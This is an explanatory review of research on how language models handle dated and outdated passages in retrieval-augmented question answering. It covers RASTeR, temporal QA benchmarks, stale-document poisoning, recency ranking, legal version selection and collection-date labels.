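A developer can have a model check each passage before answering, instead of training it to cope with bad passages. Schumacher, Haji and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RASTeR*, after their training experiments in *Context Matters*. RASTeR divides the work among several prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### The steps on one example

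The example question is "Who was the first Beatle to die?" The expected answer is John Lennon, who died in 1980. The passage gives his death correctly, as well as George Harrison's in 2001, but it also repeats a false rumor that Paul McCartney died in a car crash in 1966. RASTeR handles it in five steps:

1. The model identifies the main person or thing in the question and looks for it in the passage. If the passage is irrelevant, the model discards it and answers from memory.
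2. The model checks the dates. It asks whether their order is possible, whether they fit the period in the question, whether the whole span is realistic, and whether they agree with known facts.
3. The model turns the passage into a table of dated facts, called a temporal knowledge graph. Each row has a subject, a relation, an object, and a start and end date. The model reads 12 sentences at a time, and each batch overlaps the previous one by six.
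4. If the dates looked wrong in step 2, a program blanks them and the model fills in new ones.
5. The model picks the rows that bear on the question and answers from them.

In one version of the example, the passage also lists albums that McCartney worked on between 1967 and 1970, so it contradicts itself. In another, the passage contains only the line about the crash, so the model has to use its memory to detect that the line is false.

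The correction step discards a lot of useful information. It blanks the dates in every row, including the correct ones for Lennon and Harrison, and then shows the model one row at a time without the passage. The prompt doesn't let the model delete a row, although no date is correct for McCartney's, which records a death that never happened. A diagram of the method shows the corrected table without that row, but the published prompt asks only for dates.

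### Four sets of questions

Schumacher and colleagues tested RASTeR on TimeQA and three other datasets. Wei, Su and colleagues (2023) built the 2,853 questions in *MenatQA* from TimeQA. For some questions, they changed the period so that it no longer matches the dates in the passage. For others, they put the events in the passage out of order or added an assumption that contradicts the passage.

One of their examples uses a passage about Twitter that says Jack Dorsey stepped down as CEO in November 2021. One question asks who was CEO from May 2013 to 2020, and another asks who was CEO from March 2011 to July 2022 if Dorsey had stepped down in November 2022. The expected answer to both is Dorsey. But the passage says that Dorsey returned in 2011 as head of product development, and Dick Costolo was in fact CEO until 2015. A model that checked its answer against an accurate memory could therefore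 lose points.

TempReason asks what was true at a given time, or what came before or after something else, such as a person's next employer.

Models may already know many of these answers. *UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on samples from all three datasets. On questions without added assumptions, it answered 35 to 44 percent correctly without a passage and 66 to 80 percent with the right one. The researchers then replaced the answers and the people with made-up names, so that memory could not help, and the score fell to between 32 and 46 percent.

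That drop suggests that memory contributed to the higher scores, unless the replacements made some passages confusing. Uddin and colleagues also take it as a sign of memorization that the lowest scores were similar to the scores without a passage. This doesn't follow, because GPT-4 had no memory of the made-up people and must have found the answers about them by reading.

UnSeenTimeQA avoids the problem by asking only about invented events. Its 10,800 questions are about package deliveries, such as where package p2 is at 9:47 p.m. The easy questions give a start and end time for every event. The hard ones give only durations, which the model has to add up. In half of the hard questions, some events happen at the same time. GPT-4o answered 94 percent of the easy questions correctly, but 50 percent of the hard ones with events in sequence and 43 percent of those with simultaneous events. On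 small samples of these two kinds of hard questions, people averaged 93 and 84 percent, respectively.

### Small gains overall, larger ones with irrelevant text

Schumacher and colleagues ran RASTeR on Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), all much weaker than current leading models. They compared it with three single prompts, each with four solved examples. The "few-shot" prompt added only a request for a short answer. The "reasoning" prompt also told the model to judge the passage and quote evidence, and the "simple table" prompt had it build a table and answer in a single step.

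Every question outside UnSeenTimeQA was asked under four conditions: with a relevant passage, with an irrelevant passage, with a passage whose dates had been altered, and with no passage. In *Context Matters*, the altered passages usually still pointed to the right name. Many passages in these datasets list several jobs or clubs, so altered dates can point to the wrong one, which makes these passages a better test.

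The table shows how often the output contained the right answer. The invented events are the hard questions from UnSeenTimeQA, with their correct passages.

| Model | Test | Few-shot | Reasoning | Simple table | RASTeR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | All four conditions | 29.3% | 22.5% | 27.1% | 29.4% |
| | Irrelevant passages | 16.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 22.8% |
| | Invented events | 10.1% | 14.9% | 37.5% | 37.3% |
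| GPT-4o-mini | All four conditions | 28.6% | 27.0% | 28.0% | 31.1% |
| | Irrelevant passages | 13.7% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 17.1% |
| | Invented events | 29.2% | 17.7% | 54.2% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | All four conditions | 9.0% | 20.5% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| | Irrelevant passages | 1.3% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 16.5% |
| | Invented events | 12.0% | 19.5% | 27.5% | 23.5% |

Over all four conditions, RASTeR clearly beat the best single prompt only with GPT-4o-mini, by 2.5 points. With Gemma it led by 0.1 points, and with Llama it tied. With Gemma, RASTeR gained 6.7 points on irrelevant passages, so it must have lost about 2 points on average in the other three conditions.

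MenatQA seems to count for two-thirds of these averages. If the three datasets counted equally, RASTeR's lead over the best single prompt would be 0.6 points with Gemma, 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini and 1.3 with Llama. The 17.1 percent for GPT-4o-mini with irrelevant passages may be a mistake, because the weighting that reproduces the other averages gives about 21 percent. RASTeR's advantage may therefore be somewhat larger than published, but it is still small when good passages are included.

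With GPT-4o-mini, the simple table did far better than RASTeR on invented events. RASTeR recognized all of these passages as relevant, so its first step wasn't the problem. Schumacher and colleagues point out that RASTeR builds its table in one prompt and reasons about it in another. The prompt that builds the table doesn't include the question, and it requires dates for every row even though these passages give only durations. The model may therefore have had to guess the times before it was given the question.

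RASTeR did better when one relevant passage was hidden among 40 others. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 74 percent, compared with 61 percent for the reasoning prompt, 52 for few-shot prompting and 49 for the simple table. When the other passages resembled the question, RASTeR scored 65 percent and the reasoning prompt 57.

According to the paper, the main version of this test used TimeQA, but the prompts averaged about 5,500 words, or 134 words per passage. That matches the passages in TempReason, while those in TimeQA average almost 2,000 words. The prompts were fairly short for a test of long contexts. They also always included the right passage, so the result shows that RASTeR helps a model find evidence, and reading a few sentences at a time may explain much of the gain.

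### What each step contributes

Schumacher and colleagues measured the value of each step by removing one at a time and testing the rest on 80 questions under all four conditions. The full method averaged 38.8 percent. It scored 32.5 percent without the relevance check, 36.0 without the table, and 37.5 without the date correction.

The relevance check contributed most. With the date correction, the model answered four more of the 80 questions correctly when the dates were altered, but two fewer when the passage was good. If these figures held more widely, the correction would be worthwhile only when more than a third of the passages had altered dates. But most of these differences could be chance, because removing the correction also changed the score with irrelevant passages by three questions, and it should almost never run on those.

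When the passages' dates were altered, the full method answered 20 of the 80 questions correctly, compared with 21 with no passage. This is about what one would expect if the model replaces a passage's dates with dates from memory, since its answers then can't be much more accurate than its memory.

The checks identified 77 percent of the altered passages, but misclassified 14 percent as good and 9 percent as irrelevant. They also identified 90 percent of the irrelevant passages and 93 percent of the good ones, but flagged 2.6 percent of the good ones as altered. That small error rate matters when most passages are good. If 5 percent of passages had altered dates and the rest were good, about 39 percent of the passages flagged as altered would actually be good.

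The researchers estimate that RASTeR used 4.64 times as many tokens as the simple table on average, and about 8.5 times as many on TimeQA, which has long articles. RASTeR needs more prompts for longer passages because it builds the table in batches, although the researchers describe the number of prompts as fixed. They don't compare RASTeR with a simpler method that uses the same number of tokens, such as asking the question several times and taking the most common answer.

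### When memory overrules a true update

People add passages to prompts largely because a model's memory is out of date, yet one of RASTeR's checks is whether the passage agrees with that memory. The model has to look for dates that contradict "known facts" or include "future events", but the prompt doesn't include today's date. A true report of something that happened after training could therefore fail both tests.

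Suppose a passage correctly says that Spain won the men's football World Cup in July 2026, and the model's training ended in 2025. If the model flags the date, the program blanks it and asks the model when Spain won the World Cup. The model may answer 2010, when Spain also won, which then replaces the correct date. The table now places Spain's victory before Argentina's in 2022, so the model may name Argentina as the current champions.

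Schumacher and colleagues don't report any case like this, but models do reject true news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a test by *Wired* in which ChatGPT, without being given a passage, denied that the United States had captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. *HALLMARK* (2026) found a similar problem in models that check citations. Eight of 12 wrongly flagged too many genuine papers from 2024 and 2025, and only the two with the most recent training data kept such errors low.

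Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training had ended, keeping only those the models judged wrongly on their own, and then supplied correct evidence. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models used with RASTeR, still judged 44 percent of the claims wrongly, compared with 74 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 3 percent for Llama 3 (8 billion parameters).

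Llama's low error rate comes with a tendency to accept false evidence. In a separate test, such evidence led it to abandon its correct judgment about 70 percent of the time, even on claims it had judged consistently without evidence. The test with true claims has a weakness, because a model that tends to call unfamiliar claims false will do badly on it whatever it remembers.

RASTeR rarely rejected good passages, flagging only 2.6 percent of them as altered and discarding another 4.8 percent as irrelevant. This doesn't answer the objection, because the passages came from datasets published between 2021 and 2023, before the three models, and few would have contained facts newer than the models' memory. RASTeR also accepted every UnSeenTimeQA passage, but that doesn't answer the objection either, because a model has no older belief about an invented package.

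Lai and Huang (2026) provide better support for the reply in *FutureBench*. They asked models about news events from before and after the models' training ended, with a true passage and a false one for each question. In one prompt, they warned the model that the passage might be misleading and told it to put its own knowledge first. For older events, this reduced the use of false answers in all five models tested and changed accuracy with true passages by less than a point. For newer events, they tested the prompt on only one model, o4-mini, which gave the false answer 75.2 percent of the time instead of 82.3 and lost 2.5 points of accuracy with true passages.

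So a model can give priority to its memory without rejecting most true news. But models could answer at most 10 percent of the newer questions without a passage, and for a question about a new event, a model often remembers no older answer that could conflict with the passage. Unlike RASTeR, the prompt also didn't make the model replace the passage's dates.

Another of their prompts asked the model to check whether the passage was trustworthy, then either answer mainly from it or decline. For newer events, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6 to 56.0 percent, while its use of false answers fell from 71.6 to 60.9 percent. Accuracy fell more than the use of false answers did, mostly because the model declined to answer. RASTeR would answer from memory in those cases, which is riskier when the memory is outdated.

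Settling the matter would require facts that changed after a model's training and for which the model gives the old answer when it has no passage. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) includes 317 changes to medical guidance, law, software and platform rules, each with a document that supports the new answer. An experimenter would need to select the changes that came after the model's training. Without a memory check, four open models followed such documents 97 to 100 percent of the time, so any harm from adding the check should be easy to see.

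The experimenter would also write a false version of each document and include older facts that the model remembers correctly. Running RASTeR with and without the question about known facts would show how many true updates the question causes the model to replace with old answers, and how many false statements it keeps the model from accepting. A separate run without the date correction would show whether the old answers return because RASTeR flags the passage or because it refills the dates.

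The check should help little with facts that changed after training, because an outdated memory conflicts with true and false reports alike. It could still catch errors about older events. A developer could therefore state today's date and the date the model's training ended in the prompt, and let the model favor its memory over the passage only for dates before training ended.

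## When the prompt holds outdated text

RASTeR checks whether a passage is on topic and whether its dates are possible, and an outdated passage can pass both checks. In June 2024, a Wikipedia article read "The current Master of the Horse is Lord de Mauley." The July version named Lord Ashton of Hyde as the holder of this post in the British royal household. The June sentence was once true and directly answers the question of who holds the post now. It uses the word "current" and contains nothing to show that it is out of date.

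A model's memory may not help it detect outdated text either. A false passage usually conflicts with what the model remembers, but an outdated one may match it, because the model learned from texts of the same period. The context and the memory then support the same wrong answer, with no conflict to show that the passage is outdated.

### Two versions of the same page

The Master of the Horse question comes from *HoH*, which collects such pairs. The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and found about 3.7 million changed sentences. Most of the changes were rewordings or spelling corrections, so they used simple rules and a small trained model to pick out about 134,000 factual changes. Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) then wrote questions that had one answer in the old sentence and another in the new one. The finished set has 96,124 questions.

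A changed sentence doesn't always mean the world has changed. One question compares the median income in Otago with the national figure for New Zealand, and its old and new answers probably come from different censuses. Other edits may correct mistakes, in which case the old answer was never true.

The researchers also built a search engine that holds current and earlier versions of the articles and favors newer ones. The prompt includes today's date, the date of each page, and an instruction to answer with the latest information or reply "Unsure". As in Pham Van and Tran's test, the score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer such as "Lord de Mauley" lowers the score and "Unsure" leaves it unchanged. With this engine, Llama 3.1 scored 51.7 on a sample of 10,000 questions. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 40.0, and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion)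 scored 29.9.

To isolate the effect of outdated text, the researchers then chose the passages themselves. Distracting passages resemble the question but don't contain the answer.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 70B: right | Unsure | Wrong | Score | Llama 8B: score | Qwen 7B: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current, three distracting | 92.7% | 2.7% | 4.6% | 88.2 | 83.2 | 72.2 |
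| Current, outdated, two distracting | 80.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% | 66.2 | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| Outdated, three distracting | 14.8% | 5.0% | 80.2% | −65.4 | −62.8 | −59.1 |
| None | 9.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% | −19.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 |

Replacing one distracting passage with an outdated one lowered the three models' scores by between 22 and 38 points, even though the current passage was still in the prompt. By comparison, increasing the number of distracting passages from one to six lowered the largest model's score by about 1 point.

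The researchers report a drop of at least 20 percent, but that figure depends on the order of the passages. The table gives results with the most relevant passage first. With the newest passage first, the largest model scored 78.6 on the same mixture, a drop of only about 10 points. Qwen did far worse in that order, scoring 4.9, compared with 48.3 when the newest passage came last. GPT-4o also did slightly better with the newest passage last, so no single order is best for every model.

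When only outdated text was available, the largest model answered wrongly 80 percent of the time. With no passage, it mostly replied "Unsure". The scoring is harsh, because a model that sees only the June page has no information that Lord de Mauley has left. "Lord de Mauley, as of June 2024" would be a helpful reply, but the scoring would probably count it as wrong. The result mainly shows that models rarely answer more cautiously when a page is several months old.

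### Giving up a correct answer

Models knew few of *HoH*'s answers from memory. Ahmed and colleagues studied the opposite case, which they call stale-document poisoning, in which a model answers correctly on its own but gets the question wrong after reading an outdated document. Of the 317 changes they studied, 87 were in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. One of the legal changes was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies.

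The poisoning rate counts only questions that the model answered correctly without a document. Llama 3.1 70B answered 64 of the medical questions correctly, and an outdated document made 58 of those answers wrong, so its rate is 91 percent.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
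| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

These rates partly reflect the model following instructions, as in ClashEval, because the prompt calls the document "most current" and tells the model to follow it over its prior knowledge. A neutral prompt, which gives only the document's year and contents, provides better evidence. With it, the two smaller models still lost 30 and 37 percent of their correct medical answers, and between 15 and 44 percent of their correct answers in the other fields.

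When the prompt held outdated text, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, apparently with the stronger instruction, but only 16 of 79 in the other three fields combined. Weaker memory may explain the difference. The medical changes were recent, and without a document, 12 models gave the current advice 61 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 88 to 100 percent for a separate set of older changes.

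Recognizing that a document is outdated doesn't necessarily stop a model from following it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked the smaller Llama model to label the medical documents, it called all 87 outdated ones superseded. But it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones, so it may have been applying the label to dated medical advice in general. In a separate test that instructed it to follow the document, the model still abandoned 35 of 53 correct answers.

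### Weaker memory of changed facts

A firm memory of the new fact could help a model resist an old document, but models tend to remember changed facts less well than stable ones. Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Facts Change*, tested this without giving the models any passages. Their benchmark, evolveQA, draws on dated announcements from the cloud services AWS and Azure and on World Health Organization reports of disease outbreaks. One question is how many AWS regions support Kendra, a search service. The reference answers depend on when each model's training data ended, so no model loses points for missing later changes.

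The researchers compared 12 models' answers to these questions with their answers about stable facts from the same sources. Accuracy on changed facts was 6 to 26 percentage points lower for AWS and 8 to 31 points lower for the outbreak reports. For Azure, the gap reached 27 points, although the smallest Llama model had no gap. The two sets ask about different facts, so some of the gap may be because the questions about changed facts are harder.

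Between 23 and 54 percent of the answers were outdated. In roughly a third to a half of those cases, the model picked the current answer when given a list, which fits the earlier evidence that old facts can override newer ones in a model's memory. Telling the models today's date generally didn't help. The facts that models recall in outdated form are also the ones that outdated documents get wrong, so memory is a weak safeguard against those documents.

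### Old rules that remain correct for their own period

*HoH* asks only about the present, so the older answer is always wrong. *Time Present and Time Past* covers Bangladeshi customs rules, where an old rule is still the right answer for the period when it was in force. In 2012, for example, flight crew could bring in goods worth up to 100 US dollars duty-free. The limit rose to 300 dollars in 2016 and fell to 150 in 2025, so the right answer for a flight in 2023 is 300 dollars.

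The benchmark has 3,050 questions about 644 official documents from 1969 to 2025, many of which mix Bangla and English. Nine models answered from memory, with clauses found by a search, and with the documents behind each question. GPT-5.2 averaged 35.4 percent from memory, 57.1 percent with the search results and 68.5 percent with the documents, the highest figure in the study.

Models were better at reading a rule than at choosing between versions. With retrieved clauses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 94 percent of questions about a single document, but only 62 percent of those that required combining several dated documents. Models had particular trouble putting changes in order from retrieved clauses, because the search often missed part of the history. No model got more than 32 percent of these sequences right, while the best got 67 percent right with the full documents.

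The lowest scores came from 116 questions that began with a false statement about a rule. Even with the right documents, the best model scored only 27.6 percent. The researchers conclude that models follow a confident false statement over an official text, but their scoring is too strict to show this. One question asks whether a 2017 notice is the legal basis for tax relief on making LED lamps, when the notice concerned mobile phones. The reference answer also gives the dates of several notices, and the scoring requires all of them. A model that replied "No, that notice was about mobile phones" would apparently get no credit.

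Another task in the same study suggests that models often do detect such errors. When given the right documents, they flagged an average of 91 percent of altered statements as wrong, although they correctly identified the error in only 49 percent.

### Stating when a text stopped applying

The simplest remedy is to put dates in the prompt. *HoH*'s prompts already included dates, and the models still made many errors. Ahmed and colleagues tested dates more directly with 50 of their changes. They kept the old document, the question and the two answer options the same, but dated the question either before or after the change. The right answer was the old advice if the date was before the change and the new advice if it was after.

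When the models had only the dates to rely on, the largest Qwen model made the required switch for 6 of the 50 changes and the largest Llama model for 7. If the prompt also showed when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen switched for all 50. Llama switched for 47 when this information was in a sentence and for all 50 when it was in a table. The smaller models improved much less.

Ahmed and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use dates, but the dates alone don't determine the answer. A document from 2015 and a question set in 2024 don't show that the advice changed in between, so the model would have to remember the change. And with only two options, a model can choose the right one just by ruling out the expired advice. The experiment does show that large models follow a stated end date, which is useful if the end date has been recorded.

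To see how the date affects the answer inside the two large models, the researchers copied the activations at the question's date from a prompt where the old advice still applied into one where it had expired. This moved the models back toward the old answer. Copying the activations around the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the attention heads involved also helped the models compare ordinary numbers, so they don't seem to be specific to time.

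### Favoring newer documents

A search system can instead rank newer documents higher. In *HoH*, an ordinary search put a current document among the top five results for 87 percent of questions and an outdated one for 88 percent. Weighting by recency lowered the share with an outdated document to 50 percent, but it also lowered the share with a current one to 70 percent. It probably loses current documents because a page can be old and still correct, and newer pages on other subjects then rank above it. A stricter method, MRAG, cut the share of questions with an outdated passage from 55 to 6 percent, but the share with a current passage fell from 73 to 32 percent.

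Ahmed and colleagues combined relevance and recency in one score:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the document states that it replaces earlier guidance.

Suppose a collection covers 1984 to 2024 and includes a current document and an outdated one, neither of which mentions a replacement. The current document is from 2024 and has a similarity of 0.80, so it scores 0.90. The outdated one has a similarity of 0.83. If it is from 2014, it scores 0.79 and ranks below the current document, but if it is from 2023, it scores 0.9025 and ranks above it. This kind of formula is therefore least reliable when the change is recent.

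When the dates were correct, this ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10 points for GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen model in medicine and law, but the rates were still between 53 and 61 percent. Without dates it made little difference, and with wrong dates it never selected the current document. In a simpler test with correct dates, a recency rule eliminated all 16 of GPT-4o's errors on 66 questions. So favoring the newest text can work well if the dates are reliable and the question is about the present.

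### Choosing the version before the model reads

For questions about the past, the newest text can be the wrong one even when every date is correct. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of German law, gives the example of a police officer who orders a blood sample from a driver who seems drunk. The officer does this on 3 March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order would be lawful under the current version of the law, but that version took effect on 24 August 2017. In March, the officer still needed the judge's approval, so the order was unlawful.

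The right rule is to choose the version that was in force when the events took place. For the blood sample, that is the old version, which applied until 23 August. For recent events, it is the newest version. A tenant who emailed an objection to an eviction in February 2025 objected validly, because the law had stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January.

Prior and colleagues built this rule into two retrieval systems. Each system extracts the date of the events from the question and gives the model only the versions of the law in force then. On 312 questions, both systems were substantially more accurate than the models answering from memory, and accuracy fell substantially without the date filter. Web search improved accuracy less consistently and tended to favor current law for past cases. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so recent models still benefit from the filter.

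Choosing a version is easier when the question names it. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of asking about a function in version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js. An ordinary search also returns pages for version 16.20.2, where the function is marked as deprecated. Selecting the version first gave 90 percent accuracy on 100 questions, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RAG.

Laws and software manuals come with version dates or numbers, but the notes that an AI assistant collects over time often don't. If one note lists a service's port as 8000 and a later note lists it as 8080, a search will probably return both. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that contradictory notes were on average slightly more similar to the original note than paraphrases of it were. Similarity therefore can't identify the outdated note.

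Yadav's system, MemStrata, compares the content instead. If two notes have the same subject and relation but different objects, the later note replaces the earlier one. When the model had to answer, ordinary RAG gave the old value 15 to 40 percent of the time, and MemStrata at most 3 percent. The comparison favors MemStrata, because the tests used simple template sentences and gave ordinary RAG no sign of which note was newer. MemStrata keeps replaced notes with their dates, so it could in principle answer questions about the past, but Yadav did not test this.

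Facts can also return to an earlier value, a problem that *When Old Facts Return* (2026) examines. If the service moves back to port 8000, the old note is correct again. But if the assistant merely rereads an old file, port 8000 will be the last value it has seen, even though the service still runs on 8080. A system that always uses the value it read last will get the port wrong after rereading the old file, and one that never restores a retired fact will get it wrong after the service moves back. To handle both cases, a system has to record when a fact was true separately from when it read about it.

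## When a date label changes the answer but the text does not

Even if a system stores both the date of each page version and the date it collected that version, the model still has to distinguish the two dates. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this. They put two versions of the same Wikipedia page in the prompt and changed only the collection dates. Several models then switched from the current answer to an outdated one.

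### Three dates for one page

One question asks which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris plays for. The question date, which is the time the question asks about, is 16 July 2025. The writing date is when an editor saved a version of the page. The collection date is when someone downloaded that version. It can be years after the writing date, so it doesn't show how current the text is.

| | Older version | Newer version |
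| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Writing date | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Collection date, first prompt | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second prompt | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

The two prompts have the same text, writing dates and question, and differ only in that the two versions' collection dates are swapped. The correct answer is "Boston Bruins" both times. Each prompt gives the writing dates and explains that a collection date records when someone fetched the page. The newer version also lists Columbus among Harris's former teams, so a careful reader should easily get the answer right.

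Oh and colleagues ran this swap on 595 pages with five open-weight models, showing the two versions in both orders and averaging the scores. They measured how often a model's answer exactly matched the one supported by the newer version. When the date in the question changed from matching the newer version to matching the older one, this share fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. It fell from 51.0 to 3.7 percent for Phi-4 and from 77.1 to 28.3 percent for the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Exact matches with the older version's answer rose by 37.6 to 49.8 points, so the models mostly switched to that answer.

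A second test on 128 other pages included prompts with no collection dates. The table shows exact match with the later answer.

| Model | No collection dates | Newer version has the question date | Older version has the question date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 61.3% | 64.5% | 26.2% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 46.9% | 50.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 60.9% | 64.1% | 16.4% |
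| Qwen 3.5 (35 billion) | 68.4% | 67.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) | 71.5% | 73.4% | 20.3% |

Nearly all of the swap's effect comes from the harm done by dating the wrong version. Compared with leaving out collection dates, putting the question date on the right version raised scores by at most 3.2 points, while putting it on the wrong version lowered them by 35 to 51 points.

### What the models respond to

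A fairly sensible reading of the prompt could lead to "Columbus Blue Jackets". If someone collected the older text on 16 July 2025, the live page may still have listed Columbus that day. The writing dates contradict this reading, but Oh and colleagues also tested a prompt that explicitly ruled it out by stating that both texts were archived versions of one page and that fetching an old version later does not update it. The models still lost 42.2 to 57.8 points with this prompt.

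Telling the models not to use the collection date to choose between versions barely helped either. Losses were 37.9 to 50.8 points, compared with 37.9 to 52.7 under the original prompt. Renaming the date field or moving it below the text also left large losses.

The order of collection seems to matter somewhat, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the Harris example, the version collected on 16 July, the question date, is also the one collected first, so the models might simply prefer the earliest date. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used 16 July and the day before, which made the version with the question date the one collected last. On the 497 pages where this was possible, the older version still drew the models to its answer, and they lost 29.0 to 39.6 points. Three models lost 12 to 18 points less than in the original swap.

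The losses were still 31.6 to 53.1 points when the question gave its date as "July 16, 2025" and the labels kept the form "2025-07-16", so the effect also didn't require the date strings to match exactly.

A date label can change the answer without exactly matching the question date. In another swap, the two collection dates were one day and seven days after the question date. Four models lost 28.2 to 38.9 points when the older version had the closer date, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 hardly changed. The closer date was also the earlier one, a confound that the previous-day test removed. The researchers did not run a version with both dates before the question date.

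The stated meaning of the date seems to matter little. In a related comparison, Oh and colleagues replaced the collection date with an administrative date and told the models that it was irrelevant to how current or valid the text was. They first gave each version a date that matched the period it described, then gave both versions the later question date. When both versions had the later date, scores on questions about that date fell by 7.6 to 25.4 points with administrative dates and by 5.5 to 25.4 points with collection dates. The models apparently respond to a date near the one in the question even when told that it is irrelevant.

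In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had already found that date labels influence how models rank search results. They asked models to choose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then labelled the chosen passage 1980 and the other one 2025, and asked again. This reversed up to 25 percent of the choices on average. The study had no control with a neutral label, so some of these choices might have changed with any added text.

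Their ranking test has a similar problem. They gave the oldest date to the passage in first place and the newest to the one in hundredth, and reported that the top ten then became up to 4.8 years newer on average. But the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling that brought in other passages, even a random one, would have made it newer. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same two dates in both prompts and swapping them.

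### When the dates are far from the question

The large losses occurred only when the collection dates were close to the question date. Oh and colleagues had actually downloaded the 128 pages on 11 October 2026, between 178 and 755 days after the later question dates. They gave one version that date and the other a date a week later, then swapped the dates. Scores changed by at most 2.7 points for questions about the later date and 6.2 points for questions about the earlier date. No change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

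This doesn't fully separate distance from contrast, because dates one and seven days after the question differ much more in relative terms than dates 200 and 207 days after it. A swap between 200 and 600 days would better test whether models ignore distant dates.

Distant dates also matter less for many products. When a user asks about the present, the question date is today, and a system that searches the web will have collected its pages today or shortly before. Oh and colleagues describe a system that fetches an old copy of a page today but has a newer copy saved yesterday. Tools such as Firecrawl, which collects web pages for AI systems, can return collection dates, but nobody has measured how often these dates reach a model's prompt. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of error is possible, but not how often it happens.

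Showing the true collection date on both versions also seemed to lower scores, by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with showing no collection dates, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of the five models. Part of the drop may come from adding the field, since scores also fell when it contained only "unknown".

### Invented records and the role of memory

In an ordinary test of context against memory, "Columbus Blue Jackets" would look like an answer from memory. A model trained before July 2025 could have learned that Harris played for that team, and an experimenter might conclude that the model had ignored the newer text.

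To test whether the effect needs such a memory, Oh and colleagues wrote 128 records about invented companies, teams and other subjects. An older record might place a company's headquarters in one city and a newer one in another. The records covered four kinds of fact, half written as sentences and half as a field with a value. All the names were made up, so the models could not have learned either answer in training.

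The losses were even larger, at 92.2 to 95.7 points. Without collection dates, the five models gave the newer answer 96.9 to 100 percent of the time. When the older record's collection date matched the question date, they gave the newer answer at most 7.4 percent of the time and usually gave the older one instead. The models could read both records and choose the right one, but they followed the collection date over the evidence about which record was newer.

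This is a failure to read the context properly, not a case of memory overriding it, because both answers were in the prompt. Some wrong answers in tests with real facts could have the same cause. An experimenter can check by swapping the dates. A model that answers from memory should give the same answer whichever version is labeled with the date in the question, while a model that follows the label should change its answer.

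The losses were probably larger than on Wikipedia partly because the scores started higher. The invented records also lack clues such as the list of Harris's former teams. Oh and colleagues did not test whether adding such clues would reduce the losses. Their records came from only eight templates, so the size of the loss may differ on other text.

### Labels that help

A date label can also improve answers. For questions about the earlier date, such as Harris's team on 1 September 2024, a model has to use the older version. Giving each version a collection date that matched its own question date raised scores by 13.5 to 24.8 points compared with giving no collection dates. The writing dates were already enough to identify the right version, but the models often didn't use them.

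Scores on earlier questions rose by 15.0 to 30.9 points when a program picked the latest version written by the question date and showed the model only that one. The program must be able to identify both texts as versions of the same page. It can also discard a later correction, such as a 2025 edit that fixes a mistake about September 2024.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) examined more broadly how adding labels to retrieved passages affects models' answers. When prompted to use dates, models processed them correctly 88 percent of the time, but they could still give worse answers if the label they were told to use conflicted with the one the task required. Models did best with dates in plain text and no other labels. This fits the collection-date results, in which a second date competes with the useful one.

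Labels work better when they state what the model needs to know. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), a study of laws, internet standards and retracted research, reports that larger models chose the corrected text when a label in the prompt pointed out the correction. A collection date doesn't show whether a text still applies, so a system that only answers questions could leave it out of the prompt.

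### Reasoning and the newest models

The five open-weight models answered without reasoning first. Oh and colleagues also tested Qwen 3.5 with reasoning on and off, using the same 128 Wikipedia pages and running each setting twice. The swap lowered its score by 30.1 points without reasoning and by 11.1 points with it.

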